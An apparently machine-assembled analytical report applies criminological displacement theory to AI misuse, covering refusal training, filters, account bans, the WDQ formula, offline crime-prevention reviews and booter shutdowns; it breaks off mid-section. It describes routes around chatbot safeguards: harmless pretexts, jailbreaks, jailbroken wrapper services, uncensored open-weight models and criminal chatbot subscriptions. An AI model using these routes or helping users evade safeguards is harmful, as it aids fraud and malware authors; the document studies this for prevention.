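# Displacement of AI misuse to uncensored models and criminal chatbot services

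## What a refused user can do next

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in response to written requests. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run the best-known ones as online chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and forbid customers from using them for fraud, malware and other harm. They enforce this ban with safeguards, meaning any measures that reduce harmful use of their models. When a safeguard blocks a request, the person who made it may give up, find a way around the block, or take the request to a different tool. Criminologists use the term displacement when blocking one form of offending causes it to reappear in another. The question here is how much harm AI safeguards prevent and how much they only displace.

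A refused user can easily find a different tool because some developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. Other people then make uncensored models by altering the weights so that the models seldom or never refuse.

### How safeguards work and what they cost a malicious user

Refusal training adjusts a model's parameters, using examples from company staff of requests to decline and how to decline them, until the model declines similar requests. For example, Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, reports that ChatGPT answers a request for a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into handing over money or passwords) with a one-line apology. Some harmful requests still get through, while other users complain that innocuous ones are refused,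 according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes this kind of safeguard as extremely brittle. It can be defeated by a jailbreak, an input that gets a safeguarded model to answer a request it should refuse. The training mostly just delays a malicious user, since a refusal alone carries no penalty and he can try again at once. It works best on requests with no innocent reading, unlike a request for an email asking a colleague to make a payment, which could have many legitimate purposes. IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI's models refused malware developers' requests that were plainly malicious and had no legitimate application.

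Input and output filters are programs separate from the model. One checks the request before the model receives it, the other checks the answer before the user sees it, and either can stop the exchange. A user who has found a jailbreak for the model must therefore still get past the filters. Dylan Davis, an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, said in ITPro Today's *Cybercriminals Weigh Options for Using LLMs* that the testing and rule-writing behind filters are expensive. Filters also protect only models that the provider runs on its own servers, because someone who downloads an open-weight model gets any refusal training it was given but can leave the filters out.

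Providers monitor how accounts behave over days or months. They scan for suspicious patterns and take reports from outside, which Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) calls a "dual-pillar framework". In the summer of 2026, OpenAI banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that ran scams from the Cambodian city of Poipet. The Record reported that the lead came from WhatsApp, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI also blocked new registrations. A banned offender loses his account and the work stored in it, and may lose his anonymity if he opens another, because some new accounts now require proof of identity. Anthropic has begun to ask certain Claude users for it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

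Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to successive editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2025, January 2026 and July 2026). The number of criminals can't be inferred from these totals, because Anthropic also bans people who breach its commercial terms or connect from countries it does not serve, and one person can hold many accounts. The company also reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, after some 398,000 appeals.

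### Seven options for one fraudster

Suppose a fraudster wants to pose as a company's chief executive and email someone in the accounts department about an urgent transfer. He asks a mainstream chatbot to write the email and says what it is for, and the chatbot refuses. The table lists his options. Nobody has measured them side by side, so the entries for skill and risk are rough judgements.

| Option | Skill | Money | Risk of being cheated | Risk of detection |
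|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the request or use a jailbreak | Little for rewording, more for a jailbreak that works | None | None | Grows with each attempt, all of which the provider can log |
| Try another mainstream provider | Almost none | None, or an ordinary subscription | None | Similar, with a fresh account |
| Buy access to a jailbroken wrapper | Little | Subscription, sometimes in cryptocurrency | Real | Both the seller and the provider behind it receive the prompts |
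| Run an uncensored open model | Moderate | Free download, plus a computer | Low, but the file may carry malware | No provider is watching |
| Subscribe to a criminal chatbot service | Little | $22 to $75 a month in one recent case | High | The seller holds his prompts and payment trail |
| Use ready-made scripts and templates | Some fluency in the victim's language | Little | Low | None from an AI provider |
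| Give up | None | The money he hoped to steal | None | None |

Rewording the request is the easiest option, and it has been tested well. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) put sequences of twelve requests to fourteen models for the UK's AI Security Institute. The scenarios were romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive. Half of the prompts stated the criminal purpose, and the other half asked for the same information under a harmless pretext. A grading model scored the usability of each answer from 1 to 6, where 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information and 4 is material ready for use. Answers to openly criminal requests about executive impersonation averaged 1.62. Across all scenarios, the harmless pretext raised the score by 0.86 points on average, while simple jailbreak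 instructions added nothing measurable. Rewording would typically get our fraudster from a refusal to general advice, but not a finished email.

That result probably understates what a persistent person can get. The researchers fixed their prompts in advance, so the prompts did not change in response to a refusal, as a human's would, and they deliberately left out sophisticated jailbreaks. Much of what a fraudster needs also does not look like fraud. In one Cambodian operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the scammers used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets.

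A refused user may get further by changing provider than by rewording his request. In the tests by Mai and colleagues, the choice of model had the largest effect on how usable the answers were. Two uncensored models in the sample account for some of that variation, but mainstream models also differed. With the harmless pretext, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.77 and Mistral Medium scored 3.11 on a second scale, which rated how far an answer improved on a web search. These models date from 2025, and the ranking may have changed since. A user can still compare providers in an afternoon, and a refusal from one is little indication of how the next will respond.

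A refused user can turn to a jailbroken wrapper, a service that passes requests to someone else's safeguarded model with a jailbreak already applied, without having to find a jailbreak himself. Sellers no longer need to hide. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a service that Google indexes, with a public price list and a cryptocurrency checkout. The security firm ThreatDown traced it to xAI's Grok model and found that other criminal tools also rent their models from well-known providers. A wrapper depends on the provider not noticing it, because every customer loses access at once if the provider fixes the weakness or bans the seller's account.

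The fraudster has no such worry with an uncensored model on his own computer, because a downloaded model runs without the original developer's oversight or control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Sources disagree on how hard this is. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can do it. Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers still tend to choose Claude and ChatGPT, since open models demand technical expertise and computing power. They can both be right, because a large model for writing malware needs powerful hardware, while a small one can write a phishing email. In tests by Mai and colleagues, the uncensored model that scored highest for usable answers, at 3.26 with the harmless pretext, had only 8 billion parameters.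 The score reflects whether the text was ready to send, not whether it would have fooled anyone. The installation may put the fraudster off, as may the risk that the file is malicious. Cisco Talos warns that attackers can hide code in a model file so that it runs when the user opens the file.

A criminal chatbot service, meaning one marketed to offenders regardless of the model behind it, saves the user from installing a model, but the seller may be dishonest. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026) describes a service that the security company Sophos found in August 2026. It was advertised at $35 to $75 a month on the forum and $22 to about $47 on the seller's own website, an unexplained difference. When Sophos asked the cheapest tier for malware, it returned source code, which the researchers did not run. Cisco Talos tried another service and received a login that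 did not work, and the seller then asked for cryptocurrency to fix it. Criminals can also avoid sellers, since Lin (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that forum members were sharing scripts for building cheap substitutes.

A refused user can also return to older methods. Romance scams are far older than chatbots, and OpenAI traces scams back to nineteenth-century letters and telegrams. A fraudster who goes back to stock templates loses speed and fluent translation, two of the things criminals now use AI for, according to Rapid7, another security firm. But he may not lose much income. OpenAI found that AI-generated content did not by itself determine how well an operation did, and that the popularity of the posting accounts or the targeting of advertisements mattered more. OpenAI has an interest in this finding, but *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think-tank RUSI, similarly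 argues that cybercriminals usually innovate when an old source of revenue closes. A fraudster whose templates still make money has little reason to look for a new chatbot.

A refused user may also stop, which criminologists call desistance. Safeguards exist to produce this outcome, but it is the hardest to observe because the provider's logs look the same whether a fraudster has given up or gone to a rival's website.

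### Availability, use and displacement

Debates about safeguards often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that alternatives exist, which nobody seriously doubts. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. But this count doesn't show who downloads the models or why.

The evidence that offenders use the alternatives is real but mixed. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the offenders OpenAI bans increasingly appear to use several models. But *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) describes chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had left exposed online and that Cisco Talos collected. In these, hackers of all skill levels worked mostly with closed models. The sample is skewed toward closed models because it includes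 histories from machines running commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Still, it shows that many offenders have not switched to the alternatives.

The third claim, displacement, is that offenders use the alternatives because safeguards blocked them or grew tighter. Establishing this requires knowing what the same people would have done without those restrictions. An offender who ran an uncensored model from the start, for privacy or to save money, has not been displaced, and neither has one who combines tools for convenience. For example, one Russian-linked operation in OpenAI's 2025 report used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators, a division of labour unrelated to refusals.

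Outsiders can rarely see what a user does after a refusal, but OpenAI documented one case. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Investigators then found matching memes online. On one account, four of five cartoons carried an "AI-generated" label, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

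This comes close to showing displacement but doesn't prove it. The refusal did not stop the campaign, but the wider programme had hundreds of staff and already ran Chinese open-weight models on its own machines. It might have drawn the cartoons elsewhere even without the refusal, and people could have written the plan by hand. A state operation is also weak evidence of what a lone fraudster would do. The campaign achieved little, with single-digit views for its videos, but nothing suggests that the refusal was the reason.

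The distinction matters because it decides how much credit a safeguard deserves. Suppose a new filter blocks 1,000 requests, each of which would have led to one unit of harm. Say that 400 of the users give up, 400 move to a tool that lets them do half as much damage, and 200 get the same result elsewhere. The harm that remains is 200 + 200 = 400 units, and the filter has prevented 600. A provider that counts refusals would claim 1,000. A critic who counts everybody who moved as a failure would allow it only 400. In general, the share of harm prevented is

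1 − (s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + …),

where each s is the share of blocked users who choose a given option and each h is the harm they do there, relative to the harm they would have done without the filter. An h can exceed 1 if the new tool is more helpful than the old one was, in which case the safeguard loses credit for every user it drives there. The ordinary test of a safeguard, which measures how often it blocks a bad request, supplies neither number. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) says as much in broader terms: the field lacks a systematic way to turn safeguard evaluations into estimates of risk.

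People who disagree about safeguards are in effect guessing at these numbers. Some think restrictions only move misuse, because a determined user will always find a model that complies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Others think restrictions stop most casual misuse, because few casual offenders will take the trouble to switch to another model or service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) partly supports this view. It predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards from an open model, but raises concerns about highly motivated users who have both.

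## What displacement theory predicts and what offline evaluations found

Criminologists debated displacement for decades before chatbots existed. When a council fits stronger locks on an estate or police heavily patrol a street corner, some people object that thieves will just move nearby. Whether they do depends on why people offend. Criminologists have two rival accounts of that, which lead to very different predictions about what people will do when an AI refuses their requests.

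### Fixed pressure or a decision

According to the "hydraulic" view, crime behaves like water under pressure, so blocking one outlet sends the same volume out of another. The pressure comes from lasting features of the offender's character or circumstances, such as unemployment or the values of the people around him. A better lock changes none of these, so it can affect where he offends but not how often. If this is right, AI safeguards prevent no misuse. Anyone who is refused a phishing email by one company gets it elsewhere, where that company can no longer observe him.

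Rational choice theorists assume that an offender weighs the effort and risk of a crime against its reward, often quickly and with poor information, and that raising the effort or risk will deter some offenders. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding crime displacement*, called the opportunities, drawbacks and benefits of a particular kind of crime its "choice-structuring properties". Someone blocked from one crime turns to another if it offers much the same reward without much more effort or risk, and otherwise stops. Displacement can therefore be large or negligible, depending on how good the substitutes are.

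The hydraulic view fits badly with the effects of two changes described in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (Clarke and Weisburd, 1994), neither of which was made to prevent crime. Suicides by domestic gas ended when Britain removed the poison from its domestic gas supply, and there was no substantial shift to other methods. After Germany required motorcyclists to wear helmets, motorcycle theft fell without a substantial rise in thefts of cars or bicycles. Clarke and Weisburd argue that none of the available substitutes had the same combination of properties. A bicycle doesn't give a thief the thrill of a motorcycle, and a car is generally harder to steal.

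A mainstream chatbot is also hard to match because it is free or cheap, works immediately on a phone, writes fluently in dozens of languages, and does not steal from its users. Uncensored models require some setup, and criminal chatbot services may cheat their buyers. The rational choice account therefore predicts that some of the users whom safeguards turn away will not switch to these substitutes.

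### The forms displacement can take

Clarke and Weisburd credit the American criminologist Thomas Reppetto with first describing five forms of displacement, in 1976. Hamilton-Smith's later account of the standard list gives six. The table pairs each form with something the fraudster from the previous section might do after a refusal.

| Type | What changes | What the refused fraudster might do |
|---|---|---|
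| Temporal | The time of the offence | Wait a month and try the same chatbot again |
| Spatial | The location | Write to companies in a country whose language he speaks well |
| Tactical | The method | Write the email with an uncensored model, a criminal chatbot or an old template |
| Target | The type of victim | Send a cruder message to pensioners instead of accountants |
| Crime type | The offence | Drop impersonation and sell stolen card numbers |
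| Perpetrator | The offender | Lose his account, after which a colleague takes over his victims |

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American centre that publishes guides for police, does not count the last type as displacement. It reserves the term for changes that offenders make themselves, and calls the arrival of a new offender "offender replacement". The distinction is useful for understanding account bans. A lone fraudster who loses his account has to decide whether to carry on, but a scam compound with hundreds of workers can replace a banned worker the same day, whatever he decides.

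Switching to another AI model is tactical displacement, and it requires less change from an offender than most of the other forms. The fraudster keeps the same victims, story and way of collecting the money, and replaces one tool. But the table also shows how much displacement a researcher would miss by counting only the users of uncensored models. That count would leave out fraudsters who go back to templates or start targeting pensioners instead.

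Barr and Pease (1990) called displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the one it replaces, and malign when it does more. A burglar who takes up shoplifting is a benign case. *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (Ratcliffe and Breen, 2011) quotes them calling displacement both "a frustrating side effect" and "a manipulative tool of crime control". The second phrase means that the authorities might deliberately push offenders towards less damaging crimes.

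Both outcomes are plausible with AI. Displacement is benign if a fraudster returns to stock templates and fools fewer accountants. It could be malign if a malware author leaves a monitored account for a model on his own machine, even one that is worse at writing code. While he used the monitored account, the provider could log his requests, ban him and warn his victims or the police, but nobody can do that after he leaves. In the formula from the previous section, displacement is benign when the relative harm *h* is below 1 and malign when it is above 1.

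### Who should move and who should stop

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* names three factors that largely determine whether an offender moves: motivation, familiarity with the alternatives, and whether opportunities are within reach. Career criminals and people who offend for money or to feed an addiction tend to look for other opportunities, while opportunists tend to stop. People who offend out of emotion are less likely to move once the situation changes, because their offence was tied to it.

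The criminologist John Eck used the term "familiarity decay" to describe how offenders are less likely to take up an alternative the less familiar it is. He applied the idea to times, targets and behaviour as well as places, so it also covers a change of tools. Offenders learn their methods from associates and practice, so they are less likely to take up one that needs new skills, even if it is cheap.

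Two offline cases show how much offenders can differ in their commitment to crime. When police and planners closed down a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved to other areas. Many had not been committed to the trade and gave it up when it became harder. By contrast, Clarke and Weisburd, drawing on work by Pierre Tremblay, report that a few small teams, made up mostly of professional credit-card fraudsters, were responsible for a wave of cheque fraud that spread across Toronto and Quebec between 1978 and 1981. When banks relaxed their rules for cashing cheques, the fraudsters saw and took the opportunity at about the same time. They switched because cheque fraud had become easier, not because credit-card fraud had been blocked, but the case shows how quickly professionals can change methods when their skills carry over.

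Displacement theory makes fairly definite predictions about AI misuse. A curious teenager who asks for malware and is refused would usually stop. So would many people who ask for help harassing a former partner in a moment of anger, since the anger may pass before they find another tool. A lone fraudster wants money, so he would try the options closest to what he knows, such as rewording the request or opening another mainstream chatbot, but he would be less willing to install a model. A malware developer who already runs software of this kind would switch, because doing so takes him almost no effort. A worker in a scam compound would also switch, even without technical skill, because his employer can pay someone to set up the replacement.

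Even offenders motivated by money may not switch to another crime when one becomes harder, though. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also cites Sweden, where new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud and researchers found no displacement to the other crimes they considered likely. The case has some relevance to AI companies that have begun to ask for proof of identity.

If the predictions are right, counting the users who stop will exaggerate what a safeguard achieves. The people most likely to move to another tool may also be the ones who do the most harm. In a hypothetical group, 90 casual users would each do 1 unit of harm and 10 professionals would each do 30. If every casual user gives up after a refusal and every professional moves to another tool and does just as much harm, the safeguard stops 90% of the users but prevents only 90 of 390 units of harm, or 23%.

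Safeguards can also protect more than they directly cover. Clarke and Weisburd called this "diffusion of benefits" and thought it might be as common as displacement. One of the two causes they identified is deterrence, when offenders overestimate how far the risk of being caught extends. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three others. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because the local children did not know which buses had cameras. Caller ID had a similar effect in New Jersey, where nuisance calls fell by about 20% although only 1 to 2% of telephone customers had the device.

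The other cause is discouragement, when offenders come to believe that a type of crime is no longer worth the effort. On one British housing estate, burglars had been breaking into homes to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities removed the meters only from homes that had already been burgled, but burglary fell across the estate because burglars could no longer count on finding cash in any given house.

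Both could happen with chatbots. Someone who reads that OpenAI has banned a group of scammers may become cautious with every provider, including those that hardly monitor their users. Someone whom ChatGPT refuses may assume that its rivals will refuse too, and not try them. He would often be wrong, since Mai and colleagues found large differences between mainstream models, but his mistake would keep him from misusing the more permissive ones.

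Diffusion of this kind depends on offenders overestimating their risk. Clarke and Weisburd admit that it can wear off, as it did after some campaigns against drunk driving, when drivers learned that the risk was smaller than they had thought. People who discuss AI tools on criminal forums will probably learn the real risk sooner than people who don't. Deterrence should have little effect on people who use a downloaded model, because they know that no provider is watching.

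### The weighted displacement quotient

To test these predictions, a researcher has to compare what a measure prevented with what reappeared elsewhere. Bowers and Johnson proposed a way to do this, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (2003). It needs counts of crime in three areas, before and after the measure:

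WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the protected area, B is the area most likely to receive displaced crime, and C is a control area. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the intervention. Dividing by C adjusts for changes that would have happened anyway. The denominator measures the direct effect, and is negative if crime in the protected area fell relative to the control. The numerator is positive if crime in area B rose relative to the control.

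Here is an invented example. A group of AI companies tightens its safeguards, and misuse of their services falls from 1,000 acts a month to 400. Over the same period, misuse of uncensored models rises from 200 acts to 350. The control stays at 10,000. Then

WDQ = (0.035 − 0.020) / (0.040 − 0.100) = 0.015 / −0.060 = −0.25.

Misuse fell by 600 acts on the safeguarded services and rose by 150 on the uncensored models, so a quarter of the reduction reappeared. The minus sign in −0.25 indicates displacement. A quotient of −1 would mean the whole reduction had reappeared, and 0 would mean no misuse had moved. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits, and one above 1 means misuse fell more in area B than in the protected area.

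The quotient measures the number of acts, not their harm. If a displaced act does *h* times the harm of the original, the safeguards prevented 1 − 0.25*h* of the harm that the 600 blocked acts would have done. If the acts are equally harmful, that is 75% of the harm from those 600, or 45% of the harm from the original 1,000. If users do half as much harm with the weaker tools, the figures are 87.5% and 52.5%. The gain disappears only when each displaced act does four times the harm of the original.

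The result depends heavily on the control. If the control rises from 10,000 to 12,500 because misuse is growing everywhere, and the other four numbers stay the same, some of the growth on uncensored models would have happened anyway, and the quotient shrinks to −0.12. If the control falls to 8,000, the quotient is −0.48. A suitable control for AI misuse is hard to find, because it has to follow the same general trend without being affected by the safeguards or taking in displaced users. Fraud committed without AI does not meet the last condition, because a fraudster whose request is refused may go back to using templates.

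Choosing area B causes similar problems. Ratcliffe and Breen warn that an area drawn too widely includes crime unrelated to displacement, while one drawn too narrowly allows displaced crime to be counted in the control area, which makes the intervention look more effective than it was. In their own study of police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, they asked local officers how far a displaced offender would travel, and used a river, a park and some marshes as boundaries. A chatbot user whose request is refused faces no such boundaries, so area B would have to include every other mainstream provider, jailbroken wrappers, uncensored models, criminal services and methods that use no AI.

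Camden also shows how the quotient can mislead when a measure has little direct effect. For seven weeks from December 2004, the police put extra uniformed patrols on streets with high crime. Violent crime in those streets rose by 7.7%, about as much as in the rest of the city, so the quotient's denominator was almost zero. In the surrounding streets, violent crime fell by 53.8%. Despite that fall, the quotient came out at −108.5, which would count as worse than doing nothing under the standard guide to interpreting it. Ratcliffe and Breen reported the figure for completeness, and noted that Bowers and Johnson advise against looking for displacement when the measure itself has failed. The number of offences was probably small as well, since a rise from 13 to 14 is enough to produce a 7.7% increase.

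The quotient also has no built-in test of statistical significance. Ratcliffe and Breen suggest testing the underlying counts before calculating it. If an AI company's new filter barely reduced misuse, the quotient could be a very large positive or negative number that wouldn't mean much.

### What the reviews of offline crime prevention found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is one of the largest reviews. It covers 102 evaluations of "situational" prevention, meaning changes to an offender's surroundings that make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, such as locks, cameras and street closures. AI safeguards fit that description well. Many of the evaluations tested for more than one type of displacement. Signs of displacement appeared in 26% of all these tests, and signs of diffusion in 27%.

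| Type | Tests | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Crime type | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The 26% is the share of tests that found signs of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. The even balance between displacement and diffusion comes entirely from the spatial tests. Of the other 300 tests, 84 (28%) found displacement and 52 (17%) found diffusion. The usual summary, that diffusion is at least as likely as displacement, holds for crime moving between places, but displacement was the more common finding for the other types in the table.

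That matters here because switching AI models is tactical displacement. Only 49 tests concerned this type, and 11 found it. Even if the tests had been independent, which they were not, sampling error alone would mean the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 36%. The quality of the tests is a bigger problem. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to give a confident answer. The Center recommends using the figures only as a general guide.

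One of the better studies of tactical displacement, in which offenders change their method, is Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004). It tracked burglary after gates across the alleys behind houses cut off access to the back. After a delay, burglars began to get in more often through the front or by other routes, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

Customs fraud in the Philippines, which Ratcliffe and Breen cite from Dean Yang (2008), is a less encouraging case. When the authorities tightened their checks, importers found other ways to avoid duty. Importers are more like a scam compound than a teenager misusing a chatbot, because they have money at stake, ship goods regularly, and can spread the cost of learning a new method over many shipments.

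Only 13 of the 102 evaluations had enough data for Guerette and Bowers to measure how much crime moved. In those, spatial displacement was on average smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so the measures still did some good. Eck had reached a similar result in 1993, when only 3 of the 33 studies he reviewed reported substantial displacement. A 1994 review of 55 studies by René Hesseling was a little less reassuring, because most reported at least some displacement and 40% reported none.

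Policing is a harder test of the hydraulic view, because a patrol doesn't remove the opportunities for crime and eventually leaves. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, found 44 suitable studies of police action in small areas and could combine 16 of them statistically. For each of these, they compared the change in crime in the policed area, and in the streets around it, with the change in a control area.

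Some studies reported several results, so the reviewers calculated a best and a worst case. In the worst case, crime was about 13% lower in the policed areas than expected from the control areas. It was about 4% lower in the surrounding streets, a difference that could be due to chance. In the best case, the reductions were about 28% and 12%. The five studies that chose the policed areas at random, which are the most trustworthy, also showed reductions in both places. Most of the 16 studies were published, and successful results may be more likely to be published, but a standard correction for this made little difference to the figures for the surrounding streets.

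The original researchers drew less favorable conclusions than the combined figures suggest. They reported displacement in 39% of the 44 studies and diffusion in 43%. About half did not say whether they had looked for diffusion. In a longer version of the review, Bowers and colleagues calculated weighted displacement quotients and again found diffusion more likely than displacement.

Studies that check only neighbouring streets would miss offenders who travel further. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* is a review that combined 20 studies of measures covering larger areas. Crime fell significantly where the measures applied, and there was no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall. This is some evidence that crime does not simply move beyond the areas most researchers examine, although a modest shift is harder to detect when it spreads over a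 large area.

Crime counts cannot show what an individual offender did after being stopped, so researchers have to ask offenders. When Bennett and Wright (1984) interviewed burglars, 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented them from committing a burglary. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

The 43% is closer than anything in the table to the figure a study of AI safeguards needs, the share of blocked users who go elsewhere, but it is still a poor guide to that share. It relies on burglars' own accounts, and those who gave up for a day may have returned to burglary later. Switching is also easier for a refused chatbot user, who can try another chatbot before he has had time to reconsider, than for a burglar, who has to walk to another house, judge it and risk being seen.

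### From streets to software

Offline evaluations found that offenders moved little, which is evidence against the hydraulic view. Whether AI safeguards would also cause little displacement depends on why offenders moved so little. Bowers and colleagues suggest that opportunities for crime are concentrated in particular places. They write that if opportunity "were constant then much more displacement would be expected", because offenders could easily go somewhere else.

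For AI models, opportunity is close to constant. An uncensored model is the same file wherever someone downloads it, and additional copies cost no more than the first. No one keeps newcomers out, either. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing observes that drug dealers and prostitutes often stay put because rivals control the neighbouring streets, whereas sellers of criminal chatbots want newcomers as customers.

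Switching methods also takes less learning online. Offline, even a determined offender needs time to find new places or acquire new skills, and he commits fewer crimes in the meantime. Online, one capable person can do the work and share the result, as Lin found forum members doing with scripts for cheap substitutes. An offender who copies a working script avoids most of the learning that familiarity decay assumes a switch requires.

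Someone who uses another person's script still has to know that it exists, trust whoever posted it, and get it to run. The hackers' logs that Cisco Talos collected suggest that these obstacles matter, since the hackers in that skewed sample mostly kept to closed models although open ones were free. Some may have preferred closed models because they were better tools. But if switching really took no effort, safeguards that refuse even some requests should have driven more of these people away. Displacement also depends on how much worse the alternatives are, which researchers have tested directly.

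It seems reasonable to expect more displacement among people who misuse AI professionally than the offline averages suggest, and to expect many casual misusers to stop. The reviews can't be used to estimate a percentage for either group, because they mostly measured movement between places and grouped all kinds of offenders together. The obstacles that kept those offenders in place are also weaker online.

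Criminologists have also warned that displacement can go entirely unmeasured. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that its figures may understate the problem, because offenders can move to places that supply no data or to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. Ken Pease, quoted by Clarke and Weisburd, argued that if some burglars turn to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, each increase disappears into the normal variation in crime rates, and "even total displacement would be undetectable".

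Undercounting displaced acts is a bigger problem for AI misuse than for burglary. Burglary victims usually notice and often call the police, even if the burglar has moved to a new area, but nobody receives a report when someone types a request into a model on their own computer. In the invented example, if researchers could see only one in five of the acts committed with uncensored models, they would count a rise from 40 to 70 instead of from 200 to 350. The quotient would be −0.05 instead of −0.25, and the safeguards would appear to cause almost no displacement. The error always understates displacement, because providers can observe misuse of their own services far better than anyone can observe misuse of a private copy.

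Researchers could count victims instead of requests. A company that loses money to someone posing as its chief executive may report the fraud, whichever model wrote the email. But victims usually can't tell which tool the fraudster used, or whether he used AI at all. Their reports could show whether total harm fell after providers tightened their safeguards, if the drop were large enough to detect, but not which tools the remaining offenders had moved to.

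Another weakness of the offline studies is that most followed offenders for only a short period. Ratcliffe and Breen compared the seven weeks before the Camden patrols with the seven weeks during them and the seven weeks after. The burglars in the study of alley gates took time to change their method, and a short study could have missed the change. Offenders who lose a chatbot may also need time to hear of a substitute, or may wait for a better one. A safeguard could reduce misuse for six months and then lose much of its effect when someone releases a more capable uncensored model. Police closures of online services, such as darknet markets and sites that sell cyberattacks, allow a closer comparison because researchers have followed some of those markets for months after the shutdown.

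## Before-and-after studies of online shutdowns

An AI company usually changes its safeguards in small steps, while the number of AI users keeps growing. If misuse of uncensored models rises during that time, a researcher can't easily tell displaced users from new ones. A police shutdown of a criminal website is easier to study because it happens on a known date and cuts off every customer at once, usually without warning. If trade on rival sites has grown steadily for a year and then jumps in the week after the shutdown, displacement is the most likely reason.

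The offline studies could compare a protected area with a control area. An online shutdown can affect customers all over the world, which leaves no untouched group for comparison. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used the past as their comparison instead. They fitted a model to the weekly number of cyberattacks, so that it predicted how many there would have been without police action, given the long-term trend and the time of year. In simplified form, the model is

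log(expected attacks in week t) = a + bt + seasonₜ + cDₜ

where D is 1 in the weeks when the researchers think the shutdown had an effect, and 0 in all other weeks. The shutdown then changed the number of attacks by a proportion of e^c − 1. When the FBI seized 15 domains (web addresses) of attack-for-hire sites in December 2018, c was −0.393, which means about 32% fewer attacks than expected.

Researchers using this design, called an interrupted time series, can mistake the effect of another event in the same weeks for an effect of the shutdown. The result also depends on how they choose the weeks. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction, estimated the drop in each, and found that the five significant drops matched events they knew about. A match found this way is weaker evidence than a drop predicted in advance. Their largest estimate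 is a 40% drop lasting eight weeks from late October 2018, around the time a US court sentenced an author of the Mirai attack software to community service and home confinement. A sentence this mild seems unlikely to have prevented more attacks than the seizure of 15 domains, and the researchers list "other actions" alongside the sentencing.

### Websites that sell cyberattacks

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. "Booters" are websites that sell these attacks by subscription, for a few dollars to about $20 a month. Customers need almost no technical skill. Some use booters to disconnect opponents from online games, and some teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams. Police believe most customers are minors.

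These customers are a fairly good stand-in for casual misusers of AI because they pay little, have little technical knowledge and take few precautions. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 2% of visits to seized booters came through a known proxy, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

Vu and colleagues studied what was then the largest police operation against booters. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, which took about half of all working booters offline. On 5 May 2023, US authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in the first wave. Some of the researchers had helped the police by monitoring and ranking booters beforehand. This gave them unusual access and perhaps a reason to hope the operation would succeed, but their main conclusions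 about it are unfavorable.

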